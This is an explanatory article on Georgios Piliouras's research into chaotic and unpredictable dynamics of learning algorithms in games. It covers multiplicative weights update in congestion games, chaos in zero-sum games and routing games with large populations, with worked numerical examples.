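# Georgios Piliouras on chaos and unpredictability in multi-agent learning

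## Learning in games, and the first proof of chaos in 2017

Georgios Piliouras is a game theorist at Google DeepMind who studies what happens when learning algorithms adapt to one another. He was previously at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD), and received his doctorate in computer science from Cornell University in 2010. According to his SUTD profile, *Georgios Piliouras*, he works at the intersection of game theory, learning theory, dynamical systems and algorithms.

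Since 2017, Piliouras and several groups of co-authors have proved that standard learning rules can behave chaotically in very small games, the smallest of which has two drivers and two roads. Loosely, a system is chaotic when it follows fixed rules, with no randomness, but nobody can forecast it for long because a small error about its starting point ruins the forecast.

### Two drivers and two roads

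Every morning two drivers each choose between a north road and a south road. Either road takes a driver 1/2 a unit of time if she has it to herself and 1 unit if both drivers take it. This is a congestion game, in which agents choose among resources that get worse as more agents use them. A driver can also choose at random, taking the north road with probability x and the south road with probability 1 − x. Such a set of probabilities is called a mixed strategy. If the other driver takes the north road with probability y, the north road takes her (1 + y)/2 units of time on average and the south road takes her (2 − y)/2.

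A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In two of this game's three equilibria, the drivers take different roads. In the third, each driver picks each road with probability 1/2, so both roads cost 3/4 on average and neither driver has a reason to change.

The type of game changes if the drivers want something else. If one driver is chasing the other, one's gain is always the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If they are trying to meet, they always receive the same payoff, so it is a coordination game.

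An equilibrium is a place where play could rest, and it takes a learning rule to say whether play ever gets there. The rule at the center of this work is multiplicative weights update (MWU). After each round a driver multiplies the probability of each road by a factor that shrinks with that road's cost, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. With A for the expected cost of the north road and B for that of the south road, the update is

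new x = x(1 − ε)^A / ( x(1 − ε)^A + (1 − x)(1 − ε)^B )

The learning rate ε, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the driver reacts to the latest costs. One unit of cost reduces a road's weight, before rescaling, by a tenth at a rate of 0.1 and by nine tenths at 0.9. Written in odds, the formula multiplies x/(1 − x), the odds of the north road, by (1 − ε)^(A − B) each round.

MWU belongs to a larger family of algorithms called follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL). *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions* (Cheung and Tao, 2020) describes an FTRL agent as keeping a running total of what each action would have earned so far. The agent then picks the mix of actions that maximizes the expected total minus a penalty that discourages extreme mixes. Different penalties give different algorithms in the family, and a penalty based on entropy gives MWU.

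### Regret and time averages

These rules are popular because they can keep regret low. An agent's regret is its total cost minus what the best fixed action in hindsight would have cost. If a driver's costs total 80 over a hundred mornings, and taking the better of two roads every day would have cost her 74, her regret is 6, or 0.06 a morning. MWU can push regret per round toward zero against any sequence of costs, provided the learning rate shrinks over time.

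In zero-sum games, it is well known that the pair of players' average mixes approaches a Nash equilibrium as their regret per round goes to zero. Suppose each player's regret per round is at most δ, and the first player has earned an average of v per round, so the opponent has earned −v. Then no fixed action would have earned the first player more than v + δ per round against the opponent's average mix. By the same argument for the opponent, the first player's average mix secures at least v − δ against any action. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2δ per round by switching from their average mix while the other keeps theirs.

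The conclusion is weaker for games in general. The overall record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, which are patterns of joint play where no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

A time average is a mean over all rounds so far, so it does not show what the players do in any given round. Drivers who mix evenly every morning have an average of 1/2, and so do drivers who both go north on odd days and south on even ones. The literature nevertheless often took these results to mean that the players learn the equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, object to this reading with an example from politics, where two competing parties can be moderate on average while they swing between extremes.

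Players can also have low regret while playing badly. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024), in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, cite a result of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk showing that players can have negative regret for all time while using only strictly dominated strategies. A strategy is strictly dominated if another one gives a higher payoff whatever the opponents do.

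### Chaos on the computer

Researchers saw erratic learning in simulations well before anyone proved anything about it. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) simulated two players learning rock-paper-scissors. The players followed the replicator equations, the continuous-time limit of MWU as its step size shrinks to zero. Ties paid one player a bonus at the other's expense, so the game stayed zero-sum. With no bonus, every simulated path was regular. With a bonus of 0.25, three of the five starting points in their table of growth rates gave chaotic paths, and four did with a bonus of 0.5. In the most unstable case, the gap between neighboring paths grew by a factor of e about every 16 units of time. The players' average payoff still equaled the Nash payoff, although payoffs at single steps differed substantially from it.

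Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, simulated learning in large, random two-player games with 50 moves per player. Learning settled down, cycled or became chaotic, depending on how strongly the players' payoffs were opposed and how long their memories were. In the most extreme runs, a move could be very likely for a while and later fall to a probability of 10^(−72). *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) extended the simulations to games with more players, where complex behavior became more likely as the number of players grew.

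A computer simulation runs for a finite time and rounds its numbers, so it can't prove whether a path will wander forever. Galla and Farmer saw runs that followed a complicated orbit for a long time and then suddenly collapsed to a fixed point.

### Two definitions

A proof needs a definition of chaos, and this literature uses two.

Li-Yorke chaos is named after the mathematicians Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system has it if there are cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and separate again. Some definitions require only the uncountable set. In Lyapunov chaos, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially with time.

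Neither property implies the other. If a rule doubles a number every round, two starting points a millionth apart are more than a thousand apart after 30 rounds. Differences grow exponentially, but the paths never come back together and nothing cycles. Conversely, *Transitive sensitive subsystems for interval maps* (2019) gives examples of rules on an interval that have Li-Yorke chaos but fail a standard test for sensitivity to the starting point.

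*On the Lebesgue measure of Li-Yorke pairs for interval maps* (2009) explains that the uncountable set of starting points required for Li-Yorke chaos can have a total length of zero, so a starting point picked at random would miss it. A theorem about Li-Yorke chaos therefore doesn't guarantee that typical play is chaotic.

### The 2017 proof

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos credit the first formal proof of Li-Yorke chaos in this field to *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017). In the proof, the two drivers use MWU with the same constant learning rate and start with the same mix. They then face the same costs every morning and react in the same way, so their mixes stay equal and a single number x describes the whole system.

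With the identical roads and a learning rate of 1 − e^(−10), about 0.99995, one unit of cost divides a road's weight by e^10, roughly 22,000. If both drivers begin at x = 0.6, the north road costs 0.8 on average and the south road 0.7. The gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the north road by e^(−1), and x drops to 0.36. Each driver has moved away from the busier road, which would have been the right choice if the other had not moved. Since both moved, the south road is now the busier one, and by a wider margin. The next values of x are 0.70, 0.24, 0.81, 0.16 and 0.85, and x settles into a cycle of length two, alternating between about 0.145 and 0.855. In the extreme case, both drivers switch completely to whichever road was empty, so they end up on the same road every day.

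Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that almost every shared starting mix ends in this cycle. The exceptions have total length zero and land exactly on the equilibrium at 1/2. The proof follows x at every second round. The only values that return to themselves after two rounds are 0, 0.145, 1/2, 0.855 and 1. A path that starts between 0.145 and 1/2 therefore moves steadily down to 0.145, because there is no such value in between. Likewise, a path that starts between 1/2 and 0.855 moves steadily up to 0.855. Paths that start further out soon enter one of these two ranges.

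A cycle of length two is not an equilibrium, but it is perfectly predictable. The proof of chaos used a second example, with unequal roads. The north road costs 0.25 for each driver on it and the south road 0.35, the learning rate is 1 − e^(−40), and the mixed equilibrium is at x = 3/4. After three rounds, a start at 0.4 has fallen to about 0.24, while a start at 0.5 has risen to about 0.997. The three-round map is continuous, so some start between 0.4 and 0.5 must return exactly to itself after three rounds. The only mixes that stay the same from one round to the next are 0, 3/4 and 1, so this start belongs to a cycle of length three, which runs through roughly 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83.

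A cycle of length three is enough for the proof, because of a theorem that Li and Yorke published in 1975 in "Period Three Implies Chaos". If a continuous rule maps an interval into itself and has a cycle of length three, it has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of the kind defined above.

This follows from the drivers' numbers. We can call the range from 0.42 to 0.83 "low" and the range from 0.83 to 0.9995 "high". One round sends 0.42 to 0.9995 and 0.83 to 0.42, so it stretches the low range over both ranges. It sends 0.83 to 0.42 and 0.9995 to 0.83, so it stretches the high range over the low range. As a result, for any sequence of lows and highs in which no high directly follows another, some starting mix will follow that sequence. Repeating one high and then six lows gives a cycle of length seven, and any other length works the same way. Uncountably many of these sequences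 never repeat.

### How fragile the example is

Both learning rates are enormous. A follow-up that Piliouras co-wrote, *Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2018), identifies the rates at which instability begins. On the identical roads, drivers who start with the same mix converge to 1/2 at every rate up to 1 − e^(−8), about 0.9997. Above that they cycle, but the cycles are never longer than two steps. If the roads differ, and neither is twice as costly as the other, Li-Yorke chaos appears at every sufficiently high rate.

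The shared starting mix matters more. Palaiopanos and colleagues pointed out that their examples all depended on it, and left open whether other starts could also fail to converge. Chotibut and colleagues proved that, with two drivers and two roads, if one driver starts with even a slightly higher probability of going north, she eventually always goes north and the other always goes south, which is a Nash equilibrium. So the chaos occurs only when both drivers start with exactly the same mix, though this is no longer a restriction when x stands for the share of a large population on one road.

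The follow-up also shows that, from any shared start strictly between 0 and 1, the average of x tends to the equilibrium mix, whether or not the path is chaotic. The odds after n rounds depend only on the starting odds and the sum of all deviations from equilibrium so far. The odds stay within fixed bounds, so the sum does too, and the average deviation, which is the sum divided by n, tends to zero. For example, the three points in the cycle of length three, 0.42, 0.9995 and 0.83, average 0.75, which is the equilibrium mix.

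The drivers' average behavior looks like the equilibrium, but their costs are higher. In the cycle of length two, they end up on the same road about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent at the mixed equilibrium, and each driver's average cost is 0.876 a morning instead of 0.75. Sticking to either road would have cost 0.75, so each driver's total regret grows by about 0.126 a morning indefinitely. This doesn't contradict the theory of regret, whose guarantees require a shrinking learning rate. Palaiopanos and colleagues say that the known guarantees don't hold for a large constant rate, and that erratic behavior is then to be expected.

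### The same learning rate without chaos

The usual remedy is to lower ε, but the main result of the 2017 paper is a different remedy. One version of MWU uses the factor (1 − ε)^C for an action of cost C, and another uses (1 − εC). Researchers had treated the difference as minor, since both versions can keep regret low and the two factors are nearly equal when ε is small.

At a rate of 1 − e^(−10) they differ widely. If both drivers start again at x = 0.6, with costs of 0.8 and 0.7, the linear factors are about 0.2 and 0.3. The odds of the north road fall from 1.5 to 1, and x is almost exactly 1/2 after one round.

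Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that play under the linear version converges in every congestion game, with any number of agents and any network of roads. Each agent may have its own constant learning rate. The only restriction is that 1 − εC stays positive for every possible cost.

The proof relies on the potential, a number that every congestion game has. When one agent switches alone, the potential changes by exactly the same amount as that agent's cost. For the two drivers on identical roads, it is 1 when they are apart and 1.5 when they share a road. A driver who switches alone to reduce their cost therefore lowers the potential, but it can rise when both drivers switch at once. Under the exponential version, the expected potential climbs from 1.26 at x = 0.6 to about 1.38 in the cycle, while under the linear version it falls every round until play stops changing.

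To show this, the authors used an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in 1967. It applies to any polynomial that has no negative coefficients and whose variables are probabilities. Multiplying each probability by the polynomial's partial derivative with respect to it, then rescaling, increases the polynomial's value unless the probabilities stay the same. The authors built a polynomial equal to a constant minus the expected potential, and its partial derivative for an action of cost C is 1/ε − C. After rescaling, multiplying by 1/ε − C gives the same result as multiplying by 1 − εC, which is the linear MWU update. The restriction on ε keeps the coefficients from turning negative.

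Convergence here means that play comes to rest, and a resting point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Two drivers who are both certain to go north will do so forever, because the probability of any other route is zero and multiplying it leaves it at zero. Play is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium if every action also starts with a positive probability and the resting points are isolated from one another.

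Falniowski and Mertikopoulos later compared three learning rules that all become the replicator equations as their steps shrink. They found that the rules behave differently in a congestion game with two actions. The linear rule converges at every learning rate. A rule in which agents imitate those who earn more can converge, fail to settle or turn chaotic, depending on the payoffs and the learning rate. The exponential rule turns chaotic at high enough rates unless agents gain equally from leaving either option when it is crowded.

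## 2018 to 2021: Chaos in zero-sum games and in games that mix conflict with cooperation

The 2017 proof of chaos required a very large learning rate and two drivers who started with identical mixed strategies. In zero-sum games, MWU fails to settle even when the learning rate is small and the players start with different mixed strategies.

The simplest example is Matching Pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads with probability 1/2. This equilibrium is fully mixed, meaning that each player plays every action with positive probability.

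Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that MWU moves away from fully mixed equilibria. They measured the distance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero at the equilibrium and grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero.

Suppose the first player shows heads with probability p = 0.6, the second with probability q = 0.5, and the learning rate ε is 0.1. MWU here multiplies each action's probability by e^(ε × payoff), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The first player's two actions earn the same on average, so p stays at 0.6. The second player earns 0.2 on average from tails and loses 0.2 from heads, so q falls to 0.49. The total divergence rises from 0.0204 to 0.0206 because the second player has moved away from 1/2 to exploit the first, while the first has not moved back toward 1/2.

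The same happens in any zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. In one round, a player's divergence changes by the logarithm of the average of e^(ε × payoff) over the current mix, minus ε times what the equilibrium mix would have earned. The logarithm is at least ε times what the current mix earned. When we add the two players' changes, the earnings of their current mixes cancel because the game is zero-sum, and so do the earnings of their equilibrium mixes. The total change therefore can't be negative, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

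If some actions appear in no equilibrium, the players abandon them, and the same argument then applies to the actions that remain. Bailey and Piliouras extended the result to players with different or falling learning rates, to other FTRL rules and to networks of players.

It also persists when players draw single actions at random from their mixes and react to the actions drawn, as *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows. Once their mixes leave any given region away from the boundary, the expected time until they return is infinite.

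### Following a region of starting points

A path could spiral away from equilibrium and still be predictable. In their 2019 paper, Cheung and Piliouras studied predictability by tracking how the volume of a small region of starting points changes over time.

They worked in cumulative-payoff space, which describes the system by the total payoff each action has earned so far. In Matching Pennies, only the lead of heads over tails matters. Let f be the first player's lead and g the second player's, both multiplied by ε. A lead of f makes the odds of heads e^f, and one round of MWU changes the leads as follows:

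new f = f + 2ε(2q − 1)

new g = g − 2ε(2p − 1)

Near the equilibrium, where both leads are zero, one round with ε = 0.1 adds about 0.1g to f and subtracts about 0.1f from g. If a tiny square of starting points surrounds the equilibrium, the side that pointed along (1, 0) now points along (1, −0.1), and the side that pointed along (0, 1) points along (0.1, 1). The round turns the square slightly and multiplies its area by 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01.

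At other mixes the factor is 1 + Cε², with C = 16p(1 − p)q(1 − q). At the equilibrium C is 1, so a tiny region there grows by 1 percent a round and doubles in about 70 rounds. Growth is slower near pure strategies, which put all the probability on one action. If both players show heads with probability 0.9, C is about 0.13 and doubling takes roughly 535 rounds, while at 0.99 it takes about 44,000.

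Cheung and Piliouras proved that one round of MWU multiplies volume by about 1 + Cε² in every two-player game, and that C is positive in every non-trivial zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, each player draws an action from their current mix, and C is the variance of what remains of the first player's payoff after subtracting the average payoff for each of the two actions. C can't be negative because it is a variance, and it is zero only if the payoff is always the sum of one number for the first player's action and another for the second player's. Such a game is trivial because each player has a best action whatever the other does.

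Volume matters because a region with a large volume must contain points that are far apart. In d dimensions, a region of volume v contains a point more than v^(1/d)/2 away from any given point in it. So if volume grows exponentially, some distances must too, which is Lyapunov chaos. In the Matching Pennies example, distances near the equilibrium double about every 140 rounds. In general, the doubling time is at most of order 1/ε², so halving the learning rate can make it four times as long.

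The expansion comes from learning in separate steps. Under the replicator equations, which are the continuous-time limit of MWU, volume stays constant and the players' paths in Matching Pennies are closed loops around the equilibrium. An MWU player instead moves in a straight line for a whole round, so the pair lands slightly outside the loop.

Exponential growth can't last forever, because with payoffs between −1 and 1, each scaled total changes by at most ε a round, so the region always fits in a box whose sides grow only in proportion to time. The region must therefore eventually reach mixes where some action is very unlikely, and there the guaranteed rate of growth no longer holds. The theorem is about exponential separation up to that point, so even the simple outward spiral near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies counts as chaotic.

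The result holds for FTRL rules whose penalties are smooth and keep every probability above zero, and the two players can use different rules. In a network where each pair of neighbors plays a zero-sum game, the values of C for the pairs add up, so one non-trivial pair is enough for expansion.

Learning rates can also fall over time, even in proportion to 1/√t, the kind of schedule that keeps regret low. The volume then grows as a power of t instead of exponentially. If the learning rates start high enough, this growth still forces some paths out of any region where all probabilities stay above a fixed level.

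### Stuck near pure strategies

In *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism*, Cheung and Piliouras (2020) studied what happens after play leaves the interior. They proved that in almost every zero-sum game, if learning rates are small enough, there are starting points arbitrarily close to any mix of actions that lead to a state where each player puts almost all probability on a single action. Under a further mild condition on the payoffs, the players leave this state and return to a similar one infinitely often. The theorem does not guarantee that most starting points lead to this behavior.

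The proof begins with a more general result about any set of "good" mixes in which all probabilities stay above some fixed level. Volume expands in such a set, so some paths from every part of it must leave. These paths first bring one player close to a pure strategy.

MWU then takes a long time to return to the neglected actions. At a learning rate of 0.005, with payoffs between −1 and 1, an action's probability can grow by only about 1 percent a round. An action with a probability of 0.0001 therefore needs more than 600 rounds to get back to 0.05. Meanwhile, the opponent faces a nearly fixed action and settles on a single reply.

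Cheung and Piliouras simulated Rock-Paper-Scissors at this learning rate, starting from fairly even mixes. After almost two million rounds, a window of 30,000 rounds contained 22 periods in which both players put at least 99.5 percent probability on one action. Each period lasted about 350 rounds, so together they filled about a quarter of the window, even though the game's only equilibrium gives each action a probability of 1/3.

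### Optimistic MWU

A small change to the rule removes this behavior. Optimistic MWU forecasts the next payoff by doubling the latest one and subtracting the one before it. If heads earned 0.1 last round and 0.3 this round, the rule uses 0.5. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *Last-Iterate Convergence*, showed that in zero-sum games the players' mixed strategies converge under this rule, not only their time averages.

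Cheung and Piliouras explained this in terms of volume. Optimistic MWU multiplies volume by about 1 − Cε² each round, whereas MWU multiplies it by about 1 + Cε². In Matching Pennies with ε = 0.1, a tiny region near the equilibrium shrinks by about 1 percent a round under optimistic MWU and grows by about 1 percent under MWU.

The improvement has a price. In a coordination game, C is negative or zero. The two rules therefore trade places:

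| Learning rule | Zero-sum games | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|
| MWU | Volume expands | Volume contracts |
| Optimistic MWU | Volume contracts | Volume expands |

Even in zero-sum games, optimistic MWU can converge very slowly. In *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, including Piliouras (2026), studied games with a single, fully mixed equilibrium. If δ is the smallest probability in that equilibrium, the time to converge can grow exponentially in 1/δ. The players then spend many rounds near the boundary, where each round brings them only slightly closer to equilibrium. They also proved that no better analysis can remove this dependence on δ.

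Hadiji and Sachs (2026) found in *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes* that convergence also depends on the product of the two players' learning rates. In Matching Pennies, a product of at most 1/6 guarantees convergence to the equilibrium from any fully mixed start. For example, both players could use a rate of 0.4, or one could use 1.6 and the other 0.1.

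### What volume does not measure

Cheung and Piliouras warn that volume is an imperfect measure of instability. A region can get longer and still lose volume if it thins fast enough. Two points can also be far apart in cumulative-payoff space but represent nearly the same strategies. For example, a player shows tails with a probability of less than one in a hundred million whether heads' lead in cumulative payoff, multiplied by ε, is 20 or 40.

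Area can contract even while some distances grow, as in a coordination version of Matching Pennies where both players win 1 if the coins match and lose 1 if they differ. Near the mixed equilibrium, with ε = 0.1, MWU adds about 0.1g to f and 0.1f to g. If both players lean toward heads by the same amount, their leads grow by 10 percent a round, and if they lean equally in opposite directions, the leads shrink by 10 percent. Each round therefore multiplies the area by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, but some distances grow about twenty times as fast as in the "chaotic" zero-sum game. The outcome is still easy to predict from most starting points, because the players end up agreeing on heads or on tails.

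The expansion also depends on the players moving at the same time. *Prediction Accuracy of Learning in Games* (2024) measures an observer's uncertainty with differential entropy, which rises when volume expands. In zero-sum games, this entropy grows in proportion to time if both players update at once but stays constant if they take turns. The paper concludes that differential entropy can't describe how uncertainty develops when players alternate.

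### Games that mix conflict with cooperation

Most games are neither purely competitive nor purely cooperative. Cheung and Tao extended the volume method to these mixed games in 2020, in a paper Piliouras did not co-write.

Cheung and Tao used the fact that any two-player game splits into a zero-sum part and a coordination part. If A and B are the two players' payoff tables, the first player receives (A − B)/2 in the zero-sum part and the second receives the negative of that. In the coordination part, both receive (A + B)/2. They proved that C for the whole game is the sum of its values for the two parts. Under MWU, the zero-sum part pushes toward expansion and the coordination part toward contraction.

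Suppose the zero-sum part of a game is z times the Matching Pennies table and the cooperative part is c times the same table. C is then 16(z² − c²)p(1 − p)q(1 − q), so MWU expands volume when z exceeds c. With z = 0.6 and c = 0.4, the first player wins 1 when the coins match and the second loses 0.2. If both players choose heads and tails with equal probability and the learning rate is 0.1, volume grows by 0.2 percent a round. Swapping z and c turns the second player's loss into a gain of 0.2, and volume shrinks by 0.2 percent a round.

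The comparison is harder to see in larger games. Cheung and Tao give an example with three actions per player, in which two of the nine outcomes pay both players 4. The zero-sum part is Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of 8. The coordination part is the same table with stakes of 2, plus payoffs that are a sum of one number per action and have no effect on C. Ignoring those payoffs, the coordination part is a quarter of the size of the zero-sum part, so C is 1 − (1/4)² = 15/16 of its value in the zero-sum part alone.

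For the general case, they compare the game's zero-sum and coordination parts on every choice of two rows and two columns. For each part, they add the payoffs on one diagonal of the resulting two-by-two table, subtract those on the other, and take the absolute value. C is never negative for any mixes exactly when this value is always at least as large for the zero-sum part as for the coordination part. If it is always strictly larger, small changes to the payoffs don't reverse the comparison, so the games where MWU is chaotic fill a region of positive size among all two-player games. Zero-sum games alone don't, because the slightest change to one payoff makes a game no longer zero-sum.

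Strategies can still be predictable in some of these games. If the second player in Matching Pennies gets a bonus of 3 for showing heads, the formula for C stays the same, so volume still expands at every mix. But heads is now always the second player's better action, and both players end up showing heads nearly all the time. With ε = 0.1, a tiny region around even mixes grows by less than a quarter in total, because C shrinks to zero as play approaches the pure strategies.

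The method also applies to congestion games, such as two drivers choosing between two roads. Two-player congestion games have the same C as a coordination game, so optimistic MWU expands volume in them, even though it stabilizes play in zero-sum games.

### Learning that can imitate almost anything

In *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021) studied what kinds of paths learning can produce. They proved that the replicator equations can approximate essentially any smooth system of differential equations, to any desired accuracy and for any chosen length of time. The system must be defined on a suitable bounded space, and the game must have enough actions.

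To build the game, the proof first approximates the target system with polynomials and rewrites these as a model of interacting species whose growth rates can depend on products of populations. It then replaces the products with extra variables, which reduces the model to the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model in ecology where growth rates depend only on weighted sums of populations. Finally, a known transformation turns the species into the game's actions.

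For example, Piliouras and his coauthors built a game with 11 actions that exactly reproduces the Lorenz system. This set of three equations from 1963 is a textbook case of chaos, and its paths trace a butterfly shape. In their simulation, regret per unit of time quickly fell to zero while the mix of actions kept moving around the butterfly, so we can infer almost nothing from low regret about what the players are doing at any moment.

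The construction shares some of the 2017 example's fragility. Both players have the same payoff table and start with the same mix, though a single large population can replace them. The Lorenz paths occupy only a three-dimensional surface within the ten-dimensional space of mixes, and the theorem doesn't describe play that starts elsewhere. It shows that learning can produce these paths in a game designed for the purpose, but doesn't establish how common such games are.

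Even so, it rules out a general theory of learning in games that is simpler than the theory of smooth dynamical systems. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022), in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete*, went further and proved that the replicator equations in such games can carry out any computation. As a result, no algorithm can determine, for every game and starting point, whether play will ever reach an equilibrium.

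## 2018 to 2026: Chaos when large populations share resources

The 2017 proof of chaos needed two drivers with learning rates close to 1. In a large population, a much lower rate is enough, because everyone who leaves a crowded road adds to the traffic on the other one. *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (2019), by Chotibut, Falniowski, Michał Misiurewicz and Piliouras, modeled a population so large that no single commuter affects the traffic. The four had already studied the two-driver version in 2018.

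### Population size and learning rate

Let x be the share of commuters on road one and N the total traffic. Each road's cost is proportional to its traffic, so the cost is αNx on road one and βN(1 − x) on road two, in units chosen so that α + β = 1. The costs are equal when x = β. This equilibrium share, called b, also gives the lowest possible total cost.

At any other share, road one costs N(x − b) more than road two. MWU therefore multiplies the odds of road one by (1 − ε)^(N(x − b)), which equals exp(−a(x − b)) if we define a = N ln(1/(1 − ε)). Converting the odds back into a share gives:

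new x = x / ( x + (1 − x) exp(a(x − b)) )

Population size and learning rate enter the model only through the parameter *a*. When the learning rate is small, doubling the population has almost the same effect as doubling the rate.

If the share exceeds b by a small amount d, the logarithm of the odds falls by ad. Near b, this lowers the share by ab(1 − b)d, so one round multiplies the deviation by 1 − ab(1 − b). The deviation shrinks as long as this factor is above −1, so the equilibrium is stable while a is below 2/(b(1 − b)).

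For equal roads, b is 1/2 and the threshold is 8. If each agent is one unit of traffic and adds half a unit to the travel time on its road, the equilibrium becomes unstable above about 76 agents at a learning rate of 0.1, and above about 800 at a rate of 0.01.

Suppose 60 percent of commuters start on road one and a is 5, which corresponds to about 47 agents at a rate of 0.1. The share on road one goes to 47.6 percent, then 50.6 percent, and settles at 50 percent. Each round reverses the deviation from 50 percent and cuts it to about a quarter of its size.

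With 95 agents, a is 10 and each correction is larger than the error it corrects. The share goes from 0.6 to 0.356, then 0.700, then 0.240, and eventually alternates between about 0.855 and 0.145. These are the same numbers as in the 2017 example with two drivers, who needed a learning rate of 0.99995 to make a equal to 10.

The average share is still 0.5, and each road's average cost is the same as at equilibrium. But total cost is higher, because most people are on the busier road each day. Total cost is proportional to x² + (1 − x)², which is 0.5 at equilibrium and 0.752 in the cycle, about 1.5 times as high. At a = 20, or about 190 agents, it is 1.97 times as high as at equilibrium. The ratio approaches 2 as a grows, because nearly everyone then takes the same road on any given day.

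Researchers usually measure inefficiency in such games by the price of anarchy, which is the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In this game it is 1, so researchers who studied only the equilibria would find no inefficiency.

### From cycles to chaos on unequal roads

On equal roads, the cycles never get longer than two rounds, but on unequal roads they can. Suppose road one costs 0.6 per unit of traffic and road two 0.4, so b is 0.4. The equilibrium is stable until a reaches about 8.3. At a = 10, the share alternates between 0.69 and 0.11. At about 13.7, this cycle also becomes unstable, and the share settles into a four-round cycle. As a increases further, the cycle length keeps doubling, and eventually the system becomes chaotic.

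Chotibut and colleagues proved that Li-Yorke chaos appears on any pair of unequal roads once a is large enough. After three rounds, the share on road one is lower than at the start if the first three shares add up to more than 3b, and higher if they add up to less. With b = 0.4 and a = 31, a starting share of 0.3 jumps to 0.905 in the next round. These two shares already add up to 1.205, which is more than 3b = 1.2, so the share after three rounds must be below 0.3 (it is 0.27).

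If road one's share of the traffic starts very close to zero, it rises instead, because the road is nearly empty and fast. As in the 2017 proof, some starting share in between must therefore belong to a cycle of length three, which implies Li-Yorke chaos.

Most of this complexity may be invisible in practice. The system then has infinitely many cycles, but Chotibut and colleagues showed that when a is above 4, at most two of them can attract nearby paths. Almost all paths may therefore still end in a short cycle. As with the two drivers, the average share equals b in every case.

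The 2019 paper extends the results to more than two roads, to costs that are polynomial functions of traffic, and to games with a large but finite number of agents.

### More realistic learners

Real agents may not use MWU, keep a constant learning rate, remember everything or all learn at the same speed. Later papers relaxed these assumptions one at a time.

Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, replaced MWU with other FTRL rules. With two unequal roads and any fixed learning rate, play still becomes chaotic as the population or the scale of costs grows, and average shares still converge to the equilibrium. They also found games where a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so whether play settles down can depend on where it starts.

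Those proofs cover penalties that keep every probability above zero. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) gave an example for gradient descent, which has no such penalty. Each step lowers the share on road one by the learning rate times the cost of road one minus the cost of road two. Road two always costs 2/3. Road one costs 2x/3 up to a share of 0.7, after which its cost rises steeply. At a learning rate of 1, the share moves from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1, and this cycle of length three implies Li-Yorke chaos.

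**Adaptive learning rates.** Changing the learning rate during play can stabilize some small games. *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras, 2023) studies agents who react more strongly when the two roads have performed about equally well, and more cautiously when one has clearly been better. It proves that unequal roads still produce Li-Yorke chaos if the learning rate never falls below a level that depends on the game.

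This happens because the roads' average travel times even out over time, even when daily traffic is erratic. The two roads then look equally good to the agents, so their learning rate rises toward its maximum and stays there. The theorem also covers any other rule whose learning rate settles, uniformly across starting points, at a high enough constant, but not rules whose rates shrink to zero.

Agents who discount old experience can avoid chaos. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2023) uses a number σ between 0 and 1 to measure how much agents forget each round. At σ = 0 the rule is MWU, and at σ = 1 only the latest costs matter. When a is large, almost every path ends in a cycle of length two if b lies between (1 − σ)/(2 − σ) and 1/(2 − σ). Outside that range, a large a still leads to chaos. For example, when b = 0.4 and a is large, forgetting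 a quarter of the record each round does not prevent chaos, but forgetting half does.

When a is large, nearly everyone crowds onto one road at a time. Agents with full memory must still use road one 40 percent of the time on average, so they can't simply alternate between the roads. Forgetful agents can alternate because their average share doesn't have to equal b.

At σ = 0.5, b = 0.4 and a = 35, the share of commuters on road one alternates predictably between about 0.99 and almost 0, and commuters incur about twice the equilibrium cost. Forgetting also makes the system unstable at lower values of a. On equal roads, the threshold falls from 8 with full memory to 6 at σ = 0.5.

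*Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) models agents that each have their own learning rate and starting mix, and therefore their own value of a. If all these values are below 8, the population converges to an equilibrium determined by the starting mixes. If the roads are unequal and all the values are large enough, the system has Li-Yorke chaos.

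Such a proof is possible even for a diverse population because all agents see the same costs. Each agent's mix therefore depends only on its starting mix, its learning rate and the running total of cost differences. This total is a single number that describes the whole system. The two drivers in the 2017 example needed identical starting mixes because each reacted only to the other's mix.

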